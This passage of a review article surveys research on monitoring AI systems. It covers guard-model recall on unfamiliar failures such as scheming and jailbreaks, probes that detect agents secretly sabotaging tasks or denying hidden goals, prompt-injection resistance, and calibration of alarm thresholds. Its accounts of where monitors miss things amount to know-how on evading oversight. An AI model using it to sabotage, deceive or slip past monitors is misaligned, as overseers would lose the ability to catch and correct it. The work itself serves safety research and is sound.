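|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
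| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The detectors helped most with failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. On the three types it almost always missed, no combination reached 10% recall. Feng and colleagues note that Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative improvement on tool deception and insecure code, whose activations were furthest from those of familiar conversations. But recall on both started close to zero, so the absolute gains were small. With a larger base model, Qwen2.5-32B, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%.

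The gain from Mahalanobis distance also depended on which activations the researchers used. The best of the six versions they tried used the guard model's activations at the last token and had an average recall of 44.8%. The other five were between 39.3% and 40.6%, only slightly better than the guard model alone. The researchers compared the versions on the withheld failures themselves, so if they used those results to choose the best version, the 44.8% is somewhat too high.

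*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors built on a classifier's internal features are flawed in principle. A classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes, so a new kind of input can look ordinary in those features. Feng and colleagues accept that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training, which may explain why the activations for several of their test sets looked so familiar. But the activations of their trained guard model worked better than those of the original pretrained model, so training a classifier did not simply make new failures harder to detect. The objection applies less directly to perplexity, because that detector learns to predict text rather than to separate safe text from unsafe text.

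A third approach, an ensemble, didn't help. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and took the highest of their scores, hoping that the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. But the models' scores were highly correlated, and average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard model.

Larger guard models usually did better, but in one comparison, adding novelty detection to a small model raised recall slightly above that of a much larger one. A guard model based on Qwen2.5-1.5B had an average recall of 36.7% with both detectors, compared with 36.0% for a guard model about 20 times as large without them. This didn't hold for the Gemma models, where the smallest reached 34.8% with both detectors and the largest reached 40.4% without them. Adding both detectors to the largest raised its recall to only 40.8%. The researchers suspect that their training settings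 did not suit the largest Gemma model.

### The cost in false alarms

A novelty detector flags harmless novelty too. Feng and colleagues measured this with their 500 harmless conversations in Swahili:

| Method | Average recall, all eight types | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a prompted uncertainty score | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
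| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both perplexity and Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The uncertainty score is a language model's own report of how sure it was about whether the assistant had behaved well. It added less recall than the other detectors but caused almost no false alarms on Swahili. Perplexity provided more than half of the gain from using both detectors, with about a ninth of the false alarms.

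Even with only a little unfamiliar traffic, adding Mahalanobis distance could be worse than loosening the guard model's threshold. Suppose 2% of 100,000 harmless conversations are in Swahili and the rest are familiar. The combined monitor would wrongly flag 980 of the familiar conversations and 1,968 of the Swahili ones, a false positive rate of 2.9%. The developer could instead use the guard model alone and loosen its threshold to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations. Its average recall would be 44.1%, almost the same as the 44.8% from adding Mahalanobis distance, and it would probably raise fewer false alarms.

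The detectors also helped less at a stricter threshold, which allowed false alarms on only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations. At that threshold, every combination with perplexity or Mahalanobis distance improved average recall by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they confirm that the conversations are harmless. This seems right for a common language or a popular new tool. It is less reassuring for rare kinds of novelty, because somebody has to notice and check each one, and real traffic may contain thousands.

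Removing the false alarms may also remove some protection. Once the detector treats Swahili as familiar, only the guard model is left to catch harmful conversations in Swahili, and MOOD does not test this case.

### Training on more kinds of failure

Production guard models train on far more types of failure than MOOD's training set includes, and enough variety might make them good at recognising new types. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the withheld types to the training data and measuring recall on those still withheld.

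A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because some of the withheld types resemble each other. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. This shows that the two kinds of tool deception are related, but not that variety itself helps. The researchers therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. To test recall on scheming, for instance, they did the following:

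- **Union:** train six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other six types, and count a scheming conversation as caught if any of the six flags it.
- **All-but-one:** train one guard model on the original data plus all six other types together.

Both benefit if one of the six types happens to resemble scheming. Only the second can benefit from learning about all six at once, so any advantage it has over the union should come from variety. With Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

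| Withheld type | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Varied training data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls. For the other types, the single model was only slightly better or slightly worse than the union. Detection of scheming improved with all six base models tested, but other results were inconsistent. With Qwen2.5-32B, recall on missing tools was 27.8% for the union and 7.3% for the single model. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone.

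The comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Each of the six models in the union has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%. At an equal false alarm rate, the union would catch fewer failures.

The extra training data also improved recall more than the novelty detectors did. Over the seven types in the table, the all-but-one models had an average recall of 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Some of this advantage comes from similarities between the types, and a new failure might not resemble anything in a developer's training data. Insecure code may be the closest to that situation. Training on the other six types raised recall on it from 0% to only 1.9%, about the same increase as from adding Mahalanobis distance.

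## How far training on one task improves monitoring of another

Besides the MOOD diversity experiment, three studies from 2026 tested whether training on one task helps a monitor with another. Martin and Roger trained monitors on requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on transcripts of misbehaving agents. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on lies and tested them on sabotage. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) looked for a way to describe activations that helps probes generalize across datasets.

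All three papers report some transfer. How much a developer can rely on it depends on what was really new in each test and whether the researchers made choices after seeing the test results.

### From cyber-harm requests to agent transcripts

Martin and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Each training example consisted of an instruction, a conversation and the correct answer, "1" or "0", and the models were trained to predict only that one answer token. In the main experiment, the examples came from a set of about 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled for whether the user wanted help causing cyber harm. The models were tested on a different task, reading the transcript of an AI agent at work and deciding whether the agent had also done something nobody requested.

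They compared the result with a model trained on agent transcripts:

share of the gain recovered = (AUC after cyber-harm training − AUC before training) / (AUC after agent training − AUC before training)

Cyber-harm training raised AUC by 75% as much as agent training did. For example, if agent training had raised AUC from 0.70 to 0.90, cyber-harm training would have raised it from 0.70 to 0.85 (these AUC values are invented).

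The agent transcripts all come from one collection, which Storf and colleagues built with ControlArena, a library of environments for testing agents. Martin and Roger trained on two of its settings, RogueEval and AgentDojo, and tested on two others, IAC and BashBench. The model trained on agent transcripts was therefore tested on a held-out task split, where the environments were new but the source and definition of misbehaviour were the same. The model trained on cyber harm had a much harder test, because the data, the instruction and the kind of harm were all new. Neither result shows how well the models would do on agent transcripts from another source.

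Some of the gain may have little to do with harm. In another test, the models had to detect signs that an AI had secretly worked on a maths problem while answering a biology question. Training on film reviews labelled only as positive or negative helped surprisingly much on this test. Martin and Roger think this is partly because the untrained model's scores were badly calibrated on that dataset. Almost any practice at one-token classification might have helped. But such practice can't explain all of the gain, because cyber-harm training also raised the smallest model's AUC from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned at length before answering, which it had never done in training.

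Cyber-harm data was also useful as a supplement. Martin and Roger kept a fixed set of agent transcripts and added increasing numbers of cyber-harm conversations, each with its own instruction. The smallest model was still improving on both agent transcripts and hidden maths at a ratio of 14 to 1, although it might have been expected to become a pure cyber-harm classifier. The confidence intervals are about 0.04 to 0.05 wide, so the trend is more reliable than the difference between any two neighbouring ratios. The benefit of adding cyber-harm data is probably the study's most useful result for a developer with few transcripts from a new deployment.

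Resistance to attacks on the monitor transferred too. Training on cyber-harm data with prompt injections added to users' messages made the model harder to fool with similar injections in an agent's messages. This depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At a suitable rate, training without injections worked almost as well.

The choice of learning rate also weakens the whole study. Martin and Roger used the rate that worked best on the ControlArena test set, and performance was very sensitive to it, so the absolute scores are probably too high. The effect on the 75% figure is less clear, because they picked the rate that suited the model trained on agent transcripts, which may have put the cyber-harm model at a disadvantage.

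### Monitors that stop following the prompt

Fine-tuning can make a monitor worse at following its instruction, because the model can often work out the right answers from the training data without reading the instruction closely. Martin and Roger found two failures of this kind.

They call the first "overflowing", which means flagging more than the prompt asks for. A model trained to flag cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation, although the instruction still mentioned only cyberattacks. Every harmful example in the cyber-harm data was a cyberattack, so training did not require the model to distinguish cyberattacks from other harmful requests.

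The second problem is "sticking", where the model ignores a change to its prompt. After training the model on cyber harm, the researchers showed it similar conversations but asked whether the user was French. It kept answering "yes" to the harmful ones, although it had answered this question correctly before training. Sticking did not affect the agent tests, apparently because agent transcripts look so different from the training conversations. Developers are therefore most likely to encounter it when they rewrite a monitor's policy but keep using the monitor on the same product. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal this because it uses the old instruction. A better test keeps the transcripts and changes the instruction so that the correct answers change.

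The remedy was to continue training on ordinary instruction-following data. Mixing the two kinds of data did not work well, because training averages the error over tokens. A classification example contributes one token and an instruction-following example about 4,000, so the classification examples barely affect the average. One experiment had 3,000 classification tokens and 800 million others. Martin and Roger avoided this problem by doing all the classification training first. The gains lasted through the much longer second stage in all three model sizes. Multiplying the weight of the classification examples by 125 also helped.

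Instruction training largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. But the researchers measured the failures by the model's confidence in answering "yes" rather than by the false alarm rate at a working threshold. They also tested only a few tasks, almost entirely on Qwen3 models.

### Detecting sabotage as a lie

Examples of AI sabotage are scarce, but lies are easy to produce in bulk. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on "contextual falsehoods", statements that contradict something established earlier in the conversation. Each label therefore depends only on the transcript's text and stays the same whichever model the probe will monitor. Their dataset, FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings"), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, and exactly half of the transcripts contain a falsehood.

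Most families start from an existing dataset in which an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely. The researchers added a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to which "Yes" is a lie only if the earlier answer was false. About 39,000 of the follow-up replies are stock phrases that appear under both labels, so a probe has to use the context to classify them correctly. The researchers also balanced reply length and the number of messages, and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Two versions of one model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote 47% of the replies, which limits the variety of the data.

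The follow-up question also turns a lie detector into a sabotage monitor. After each of an agent's tool calls, the researchers asked, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", and had the probe score both versions:

score = falsehood score for "No." − falsehood score for "Yes."

If the agent has secretly transferred money, "No." is a lie and "Yes." is true, so the score should be high. If it has only done its job, the score should be low. The subtraction cancels anything about the transcript that raises the scores for both answers equally.

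The probes were tested on two collections of agent transcripts that were not in FIBS. The SHADE-Arena transcripts covered 14 scenarios, each with 25 honest runs and 25 in which a system prompt told the agent to carry out a hidden side task. The BashArena transcripts covered 628 programming and system-administration tasks, with four possible side tasks, such as leaking passwords or disabling a firewall. A language model marked the step where each side task began, and that step and all later ones counted as harmful.

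With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. The table gives results on BashArena for a probe called EFC, which combines activations from several layers across the last exchange, using both their average and how they vary together. All recall figures are at a 1% false positive rate.

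| Agent | Recall, EFC probe | Recall, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recall, agent monitoring itself | AUC, EFC probe | AUC, best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | – | 0.972 | 0.967 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% | 0.991 | 0.978 |

Nemotron-3 Ultra gave the maximum suspicion score to just over 1% of its own harmless steps, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate down to 1%. The probes also cost far less to run than the text monitors. These are strong results for a monitor never trained on these agent tasks.

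Hollinsworth and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their conclusion that their probes outperformed every text monitor that was given only the agent's actions. On SHADE-Arena, with Kimi K3 as the agent and a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of harmful steps and the best probe caught 64.5%. When the threshold allowed 5% false alarms, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 88.9% of Nemotron-3 Ultra's harmful steps, ten points more than the best probe. These figures count a text monitor's refusal to answer as a flag. The probes also did badly on small agents. None caught more than 14% of Qwen3.5-2B's harmful steps at the 1% threshold.

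A false positive rate of 1% per step also adds up over a long run. Honest BashArena runs with Qwen3.5-397B average about 78 steps, so if false alarms were independent, about 54% of those runs would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster, which would make the true share lower, but the researchers say that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

### What the sabotage tests leave uncertain

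Hollinsworth and colleagues tuned the probes' training settings on held-out FIBS data rather than on agent transcripts, which is the best feature of the design. However, several later choices depended on the agent tests.

The follow-up question is the most important of these. On BashArena, the researchers replaced the SHADE-Arena question above with "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because the more general question caused false alarms in long runs. For Qwen3.5-397B, the change raised the probes' AUC by 0.03 to 0.06. The EFC probe beat Claude Haiku 5.5 by only 0.004, so it would probably have scored lower than Haiku with the SHADE-Arena question. The new question also describes exactly what the benchmark contains, and a developer won't usually know what form sabotage will take.

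The researchers set each threshold on the harmless steps of the same test, which makes the comparison between monitors fair but doesn't show that a threshold chosen beforehand would work. They also left out 12 of SHADE-Arena's 26 scenarios because the side tasks were hard to label one step at a time, so sabotage spread over many individually innocent steps is underrepresented. The best type of probe also varied, and a developer would have to choose one without knowing which would do best. EFC was best for Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, but for Nemotron-3 Ultra it caught 29.1% of harmful steps, compared with 45.6% for a set of simple linear probes.

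The probes may also have had an advantage over the text monitors, because they apparently read activations from a model that was given the agent's system prompt, which spelled out the side task. The text monitors were not given that prompt. Detecting the instruction would not have been enough to classify every step correctly, since steps before the side task began counted as harmless. Still, an agent that develops a harmful goal of its own would have no such instruction in its context, so the probes would lose any advantage they got from it.

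Increasing the training data from 39,000 examples to the full set raised AUC for all 12 combinations of probe and large agent, although three of the gains were within the margin of error. With 39,000 examples, making the data more varied by doubling the number of families from 14 to 28 changed the average AUC by no more than 0.005. All 28 families are about lying, so the result may not hold for adding entirely different kinds of failure.

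### Lies that the text does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript, because the label depends on what the model believes. In one test, they asked each model multiple-choice questions and kept those it answered the same way all ten times. They then gave it a hint pointing to another answer and checked whether the probe could detect when the model had abandoned its belief.

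Here they set the threshold in advance, so that 5% of honest FIBS examples exceeded it. The axial probe, a small transformer that reads across both tokens and layers, caught 53–97% of the lies on the larger models and wrongly flagged 0–7% of honest answers. On the two smallest models, the axial and EFC probes wrongly flagged 20–97% of honest answers. These results are better evidence of how the probes would perform in deployment than the sabotage results, because the threshold came entirely from the training distribution. The results also show that a threshold that works on one model can fail on a smaller one, even after the developer retrains the probe.

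The researchers also tested the axial probe on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had each learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One gave wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in Spanish, and another recommended a fictional cloud company to business customers. The probe's AUC for separating false denials from honest ones ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.908. A simple baseline did as well, with a median AUC of 0.913. For this baseline, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of a confession and a denial.

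The probe scored 0.63 on the model that deliberately failed maths questions, and 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the model doing so. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until something in the conversation brings it up. If so, the probe was not exactly wrong, but a developer who questioned the model before release would still have missed the problem.

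### Describing activations by persona

Mahadik and Skapars changed the probe's inputs instead of its training data. A language model can write as many different characters, and they reasoned that deceptive replies on any subject might have something in common with the voice of a deceptive character. A probe that could use only the differences between characters would be less able to learn a dataset's quirks.

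For deception, they built the new inputs as follows:

1. Have the model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker, and its default assistant character.
2. Put the same ten questions to every character, using two versions of its instructions. The questions are about what to disclose, for instance in a report that would make the writer look bad.
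3. Average the activations over each character's replies, then subtract the average over all characters.
4. Find the directions along which the characters differ most, using principal component analysis. The first direction separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones.
5. Reduce each new reply to its position along the first three directions, and train an ordinary linear probe on those three numbers.

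Mahadik and Skapars did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser. Building the directions requires no labelled examples from the datasets the probe is later tested on. They also used the first direction as a monitor on its own and, separately, the difference between the average harmful and average harmless characters. Both monitors had some success on datasets that were not used to build the directions.

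The researchers used five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, mostly with the small model Llama 3.2-3B. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. For most pairs of datasets, the three-number probes had higher AUCs than probes on the full activations. The gains were largest where the full-activation probes transferred badly. On some pairs where those probes already did well, the three-number probes did worse, including some where the training and test data came from the same dataset. Directions made by combining the characters for both behaviours also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

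The evidence is thinner than in the other two studies. The test sets contain between 22 and 201 examples. With 11 harmful and 11 harmless examples and an AUC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.11, so an improvement of 0.1 on the smallest test set means little by itself. The datasets aren't all independent, since three of the five for deception come from one benchmark and three of the five for sycophancy from another. The smallest training set has only 84 examples, which a probe with thousands of weights can easily overfit, so part of the gain may come from having three inputs instead of thousands. Comparisons with random directions, and with directions computed from the datasets themselves, only partly address this, because the researchers tried only one strength of penalty on large weights when training the ordinary probe.

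Mahadik and Skapars also explored several families of characters before settling on these, and they don't describe using separate datasets to choose. If they compared the characters on the ten evaluation datasets, the gain they report is somewhat too high. The directions might also shift when a developer uses them. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents the same trait differently depending on the character it is playing, and that probes may get worse as the model moves away from its usual assistant character, which is when a monitor for deception has to work.

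### What was new in each test

The studies differ more in the kind of novelty they tested than their similar conclusions suggest.

| Test | New at test time | Not new | Choices that used the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger: cyber-harm training, agent transcripts | Task, domain, prompt and kind of failure | The language model used as the monitor | Learning rate |
| Martin and Roger: agent training, agent transcripts | Agent environments | Collection and kind of failure | Learning rate |
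| Hollinsworth and colleagues: sabotage | Tasks, domain and, in part, kind of failure | Monitored model | Follow-up question, threshold and selection of scenarios |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: changed answers after a hint | Kind of falsehood | Monitored model | None for the results at the FIBS threshold, as far as reported |
| Mahadik and Skapars: one behaviour | Source dataset | Behaviour and monitored model | Possibly the characters |
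| Mahadik and Skapars: both behaviours | Source dataset and, for some pairs, behaviour | Monitored model | Possibly the characters |

Martin and Roger's first test changed the most things at once, so it is the best evidence that a monitor can learn something general about misconduct. For the same reason, it can't show which change caused the missing 25%. Training and use differ about as much in the sabotage tests, but the follow-up question narrows the gap by getting the agent to lie about its sabotage, and the probes had learned to detect lies. This is a sensible design for a monitor, though the result depends on finding a question that the agent would answer falsely if it had misbehaved.

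Nested validation would have avoided most of the choices in the last column. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, could have picked the follow-up question and the threshold on SHADE-Arena, then tested them once on BashArena without changing either. The published results suggest that the probes would still have worked on BashArena, but with a smaller advantage over text monitors, or none.

None of the studies moved a trained probe to a different model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes for each of their nine agents and for each model with a hidden goal, so their results support reusing the training data and the method, but not the probe itself. A text monitor like Martin and Roger's can run on a new agent's transcripts without retraining, although its accuracy may change with the agent's style. In BashArena runs with a side task, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra often used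 phrases like "side task" or "penetration test" in their visible text or commands, while Kimi K3 rarely did. A monitor that relied on such phrases would rarely find them if the developer switched to an agent like Kimi K3.

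## Checking a monitor after deployment

Because AUC ignores the threshold, a monitor can rank new conversations as well as it ranked the old ones and still fail in use. If harmless conversations in a new deployment score slightly higher than those the developer used to set the threshold, more of them will cross it. If all scores are lower, the monitor will miss harmful conversations.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested alarm thresholds on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. The probes read an agent's activations just after a tool result containing an injection and predicted whether the agent would carry out the injected instruction. The agent attempted each case up to ten times, and Gao counted the case as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor. Gao set thresholds on separate cases to keep the false-alarm rate below 10%. On the test cases, the rate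 was 18.7% for the main probe and 20.0% for a version that also used the text. If both sets of cases had the same distribution, the chance of a rate as high as 18.7% would have been about 0.2%. The test cases involved different user tasks, which may explain the higher rates.

Another probe erred in the opposite direction. Its AUC was 0.92, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed an injection. It also raised no false alarms, which suggests the threshold was too strict for the new cases.

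Part of this gap arises because the AUC of 0.92 describes single attempts, whereas a reviewer's workload depends on how many whole cases raise an alarm. False alarms add up over the repeated attempts in a case, just as they do over the steps of a long run.

### Alarm counts when harm is rare

Suppose a monitor scores one million conversations, 100 of them harmful. Its recall is 39%, about the average for the guard model that Feng and colleagues tested on MOOD. In the new deployment, only the harmless conversations score higher, so the false positive rate rises from 1% to 5% while recall stays the same.

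| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms per harmful conversation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 | 9,999 | 257 |
| 5% | 39 | 49,995 | 1,283 |

If a person needs two minutes to review each alarm, the total review time grows from about 335 hours to about 1,670. Even the 1% false positive rate is hard to manage, since it would have to be about 0.004% for half of the alarms to be real. This is one reason to pass flagged conversations to a second, more expensive monitor before anyone reads them.

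Developers can notice this kind of drift without labelling anything. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share of conversations the monitor flags almost equals its false positive rate. If that share climbs from 1% to 5%, either the threshold has drifted or harmful use has risen enormously, and reviewing a small sample of the alarms will show which.

A fall in recall is much harder to see. If the monitor in the example stopped catching anything harmful, the number of alarms at the 1% rate would fall only from 10,038 to 9,999.

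A developer could also reset the threshold automatically so that the monitor always flags the top 1% of recent traffic. This keeps the workload steady, but recall can still fall. The automatic reset would also raise the threshold during a large wave of attacks, when the developer would most want extra alarms.

### Conformal threshold setting

Conformal threshold setting uses labelled calibration data to choose a threshold that limits one kind of error. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that score a reply or conversation as it unfolds. Their version is known as CRC Monitor, after "conformal risk control". A high score means "safe" here, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold λ, so raising λ causes more alarms. To limit false alarms, the developer does the following:

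1. Collect n safe conversations and record the lowest score in each.
2. For each possible λ, count the conversations whose lowest score is below it. Call this number k. These are the false alarms that λ would have caused.
3. Choose the largest λ that satisfies the formula below, where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate.

n/(n + 1) × k/n + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε, which simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

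With 199 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 9. If a new safe conversation comes from the same source as the other 199, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. With k = 9, it triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which has a probability of 10/200, or exactly 5%.

The formula also gives the minimum size of the calibration set. Even when k is 0, 1/(n + 1) must be at most ε, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 safe conversations and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999.

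This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. The developer has only one, and an unlucky set could lead to a false alarm rate above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Gao uses a rule of this kind, which would allow four false alarms in the same 199 conversations instead of nine. The rule needs at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. On one benchmark of web agents, Gao had only 23 such cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the rule set no threshold.

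The guarantee covers false alarms, not how much harm the monitor catches. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work by Schirmer and colleagues, gives results for a false-alarm limit of 20%, far looser than most developers would accept. CRC Monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in FineHarm, using scores from a model fine-tuned for that dataset. It caught only 32% of harmful conversations in Anthropic's red-teaming data, using scores from Llama Guard. A more complicated method that uses the whole history of scores caught 54% of those conversations, but raised its alarms later.

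A developer can instead limit missed detections by calibrating on unsafe conversations and choosing the smallest λ that satisfies the corresponding formula. One threshold usually can't meet strict limits on both missed detections and false alarms. When Schirmer and colleagues set a low limit on missed detections, the false alarm rate was high.

Both guarantees require the calibration and deployment data to be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which the conversations arrive carries no information about them. Random samples from the same unchanging traffic meet this condition, but conversations from an old product and a new one usually don't. When the condition isn't met, the false alarm rate can exceed the bound calculated from the calibration data. For Gao's main probe, that 95% upper bound was 8.9%, but the rate on the test cases was more than twice as high.

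Conformal threshold setting therefore can't validate a monitor for a context that is missing from the calibration data. It is more useful after deployment begins, because a random sample of live traffic contains plenty of harmless conversations for setting the false alarm rate. Limiting missed detections is harder, because live traffic contains few harmful conversations and attackers adapt to the monitor, which makes future attacks unlike past ones.

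### Estimating recall from live traffic

To estimate recall, a developer has to know how many harmful conversations the monitor missed, and all of those are unflagged. Labelling only the flagged conversations shows what share of the alarms are real, but that share doesn't depend on how many harmful conversations were missed.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) uses a keyword filter to illustrate the problem. The filter was applied to 1.7 million online comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones. Of the comments it removed, 58% were toxic.

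Labelling a simple random sample of the unflagged comments would reveal this, but it wastes effort when harm is rare. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling. The developer divides all conversations into bands by score, draws a random sample from each band and has people label it. Each labelled conversation then counts as 1/π conversations, where π is the share of its band that the developer sampled:

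estimated number harmful = sum of 1/π over all labelled conversations that are harmful

estimated recall = (the same sum over flagged conversations only) / (estimated number harmful)

Here is an invented example with one million conversations:

| Score band | Conversations | Labelled | Weight (1/π) | Harmful ones found | Estimated number harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
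| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| All lower scores | 900,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 40/70, or 57%. The estimated false positive rate is 9,960 false alarms among 999,930 harmless conversations, or 1.0%.

The estimate of the false positive rate is precise, but the recall estimate is nearly worthless. Reviewers found no harmful conversations among the 3,000 they labeled from the lowest band, but at 95% confidence the band could still contain up to about 900, which would put recall at about 4%. A single harmful conversation in that sample would have counted as 300 and cut the recall estimate from 57% to 11%. If the band contained 30 harmful conversations, the developer would have to label about 86,000 conversations from it to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

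Real audits have the same difficulty. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes an audit of 4,800 conversations that a language model had classified as non-toxic and a second check had not flagged for review. Four were toxic (0.083%, 95% confidence interval 0.023% to 0.213%). Across a million such conversations, that interval would mean 230 to 2,130 missed cases.

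Stratified sampling gives unbiased estimates even if the scores are poor, because it uses them only to form the bands. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about bands based on a model's reported confidence. Good scores make the estimates more precise. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best designs needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation in which sampling 60 examples from each of ten score bands gave a recall estimate with a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. Wei and colleagues suggest using bands with equal numbers of items and taking a small pilot sample to find where more labels would help most.

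A monitor's own scores are a poor guide to its blind spots, since the harmful conversations it is worst at recognizing may be in the lowest score band. A developer could form additional bands from a second monitor's scores or a novelty detector, but would still need a probability sample rather than a hand-picked one. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports 92.4% agreement between a language model's labels and a person's, but notes that this figure comes from a targeted sample and doesn't measure label accuracy in the whole population.

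### Mistakes by the labeller

Language models can label far more conversations than people can. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a language model labels the sample. The system then divides each item's views by its selection probability to correct for the uneven sampling. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimates generally become less precise but not biased.

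The labelling model's false positives are a more serious problem. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the content it flags doesn't break the policy.

Harm is ten times rarer in the earlier example, where 100 of one million conversations were harmful. A labeller that found all 100 but mislabelled 0.1% of the rest would report about 1,100 harmful conversations. The monitor would have flagged about 49 of these, so its recall would appear to be 4.5% instead of 39%.

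If the labeller has a recall of r and a false positive rate of f, a developer can correct the measured share of harmful conversations:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

The correction works only if f is known very precisely. Here the measured share is 0.11%, so overestimating f by 0.01 percentage points would reduce the corrected share to zero. It is safer to have people check every conversation that the labeller marks as harmful. There are usually few of these, but checking them doesn't reveal the harmful conversations that the labeller missed.

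No sample of practical size will measure recall well for the rarest harms. Staged attacks can supply more harmful examples, but recall measured on them applies only to similar attacks.

### Updates to the monitored model

A validation result applies to a specific pair of monitor and model. For probes, even an update to the same model can matter, because it can change the activations they take as input. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models, then retested the unchanged probes after updating the models. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations at lower precision to save memory, and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. A "case" in the table is one combination of model, update, monitoring task, layer and probe.

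| Update | Cases | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
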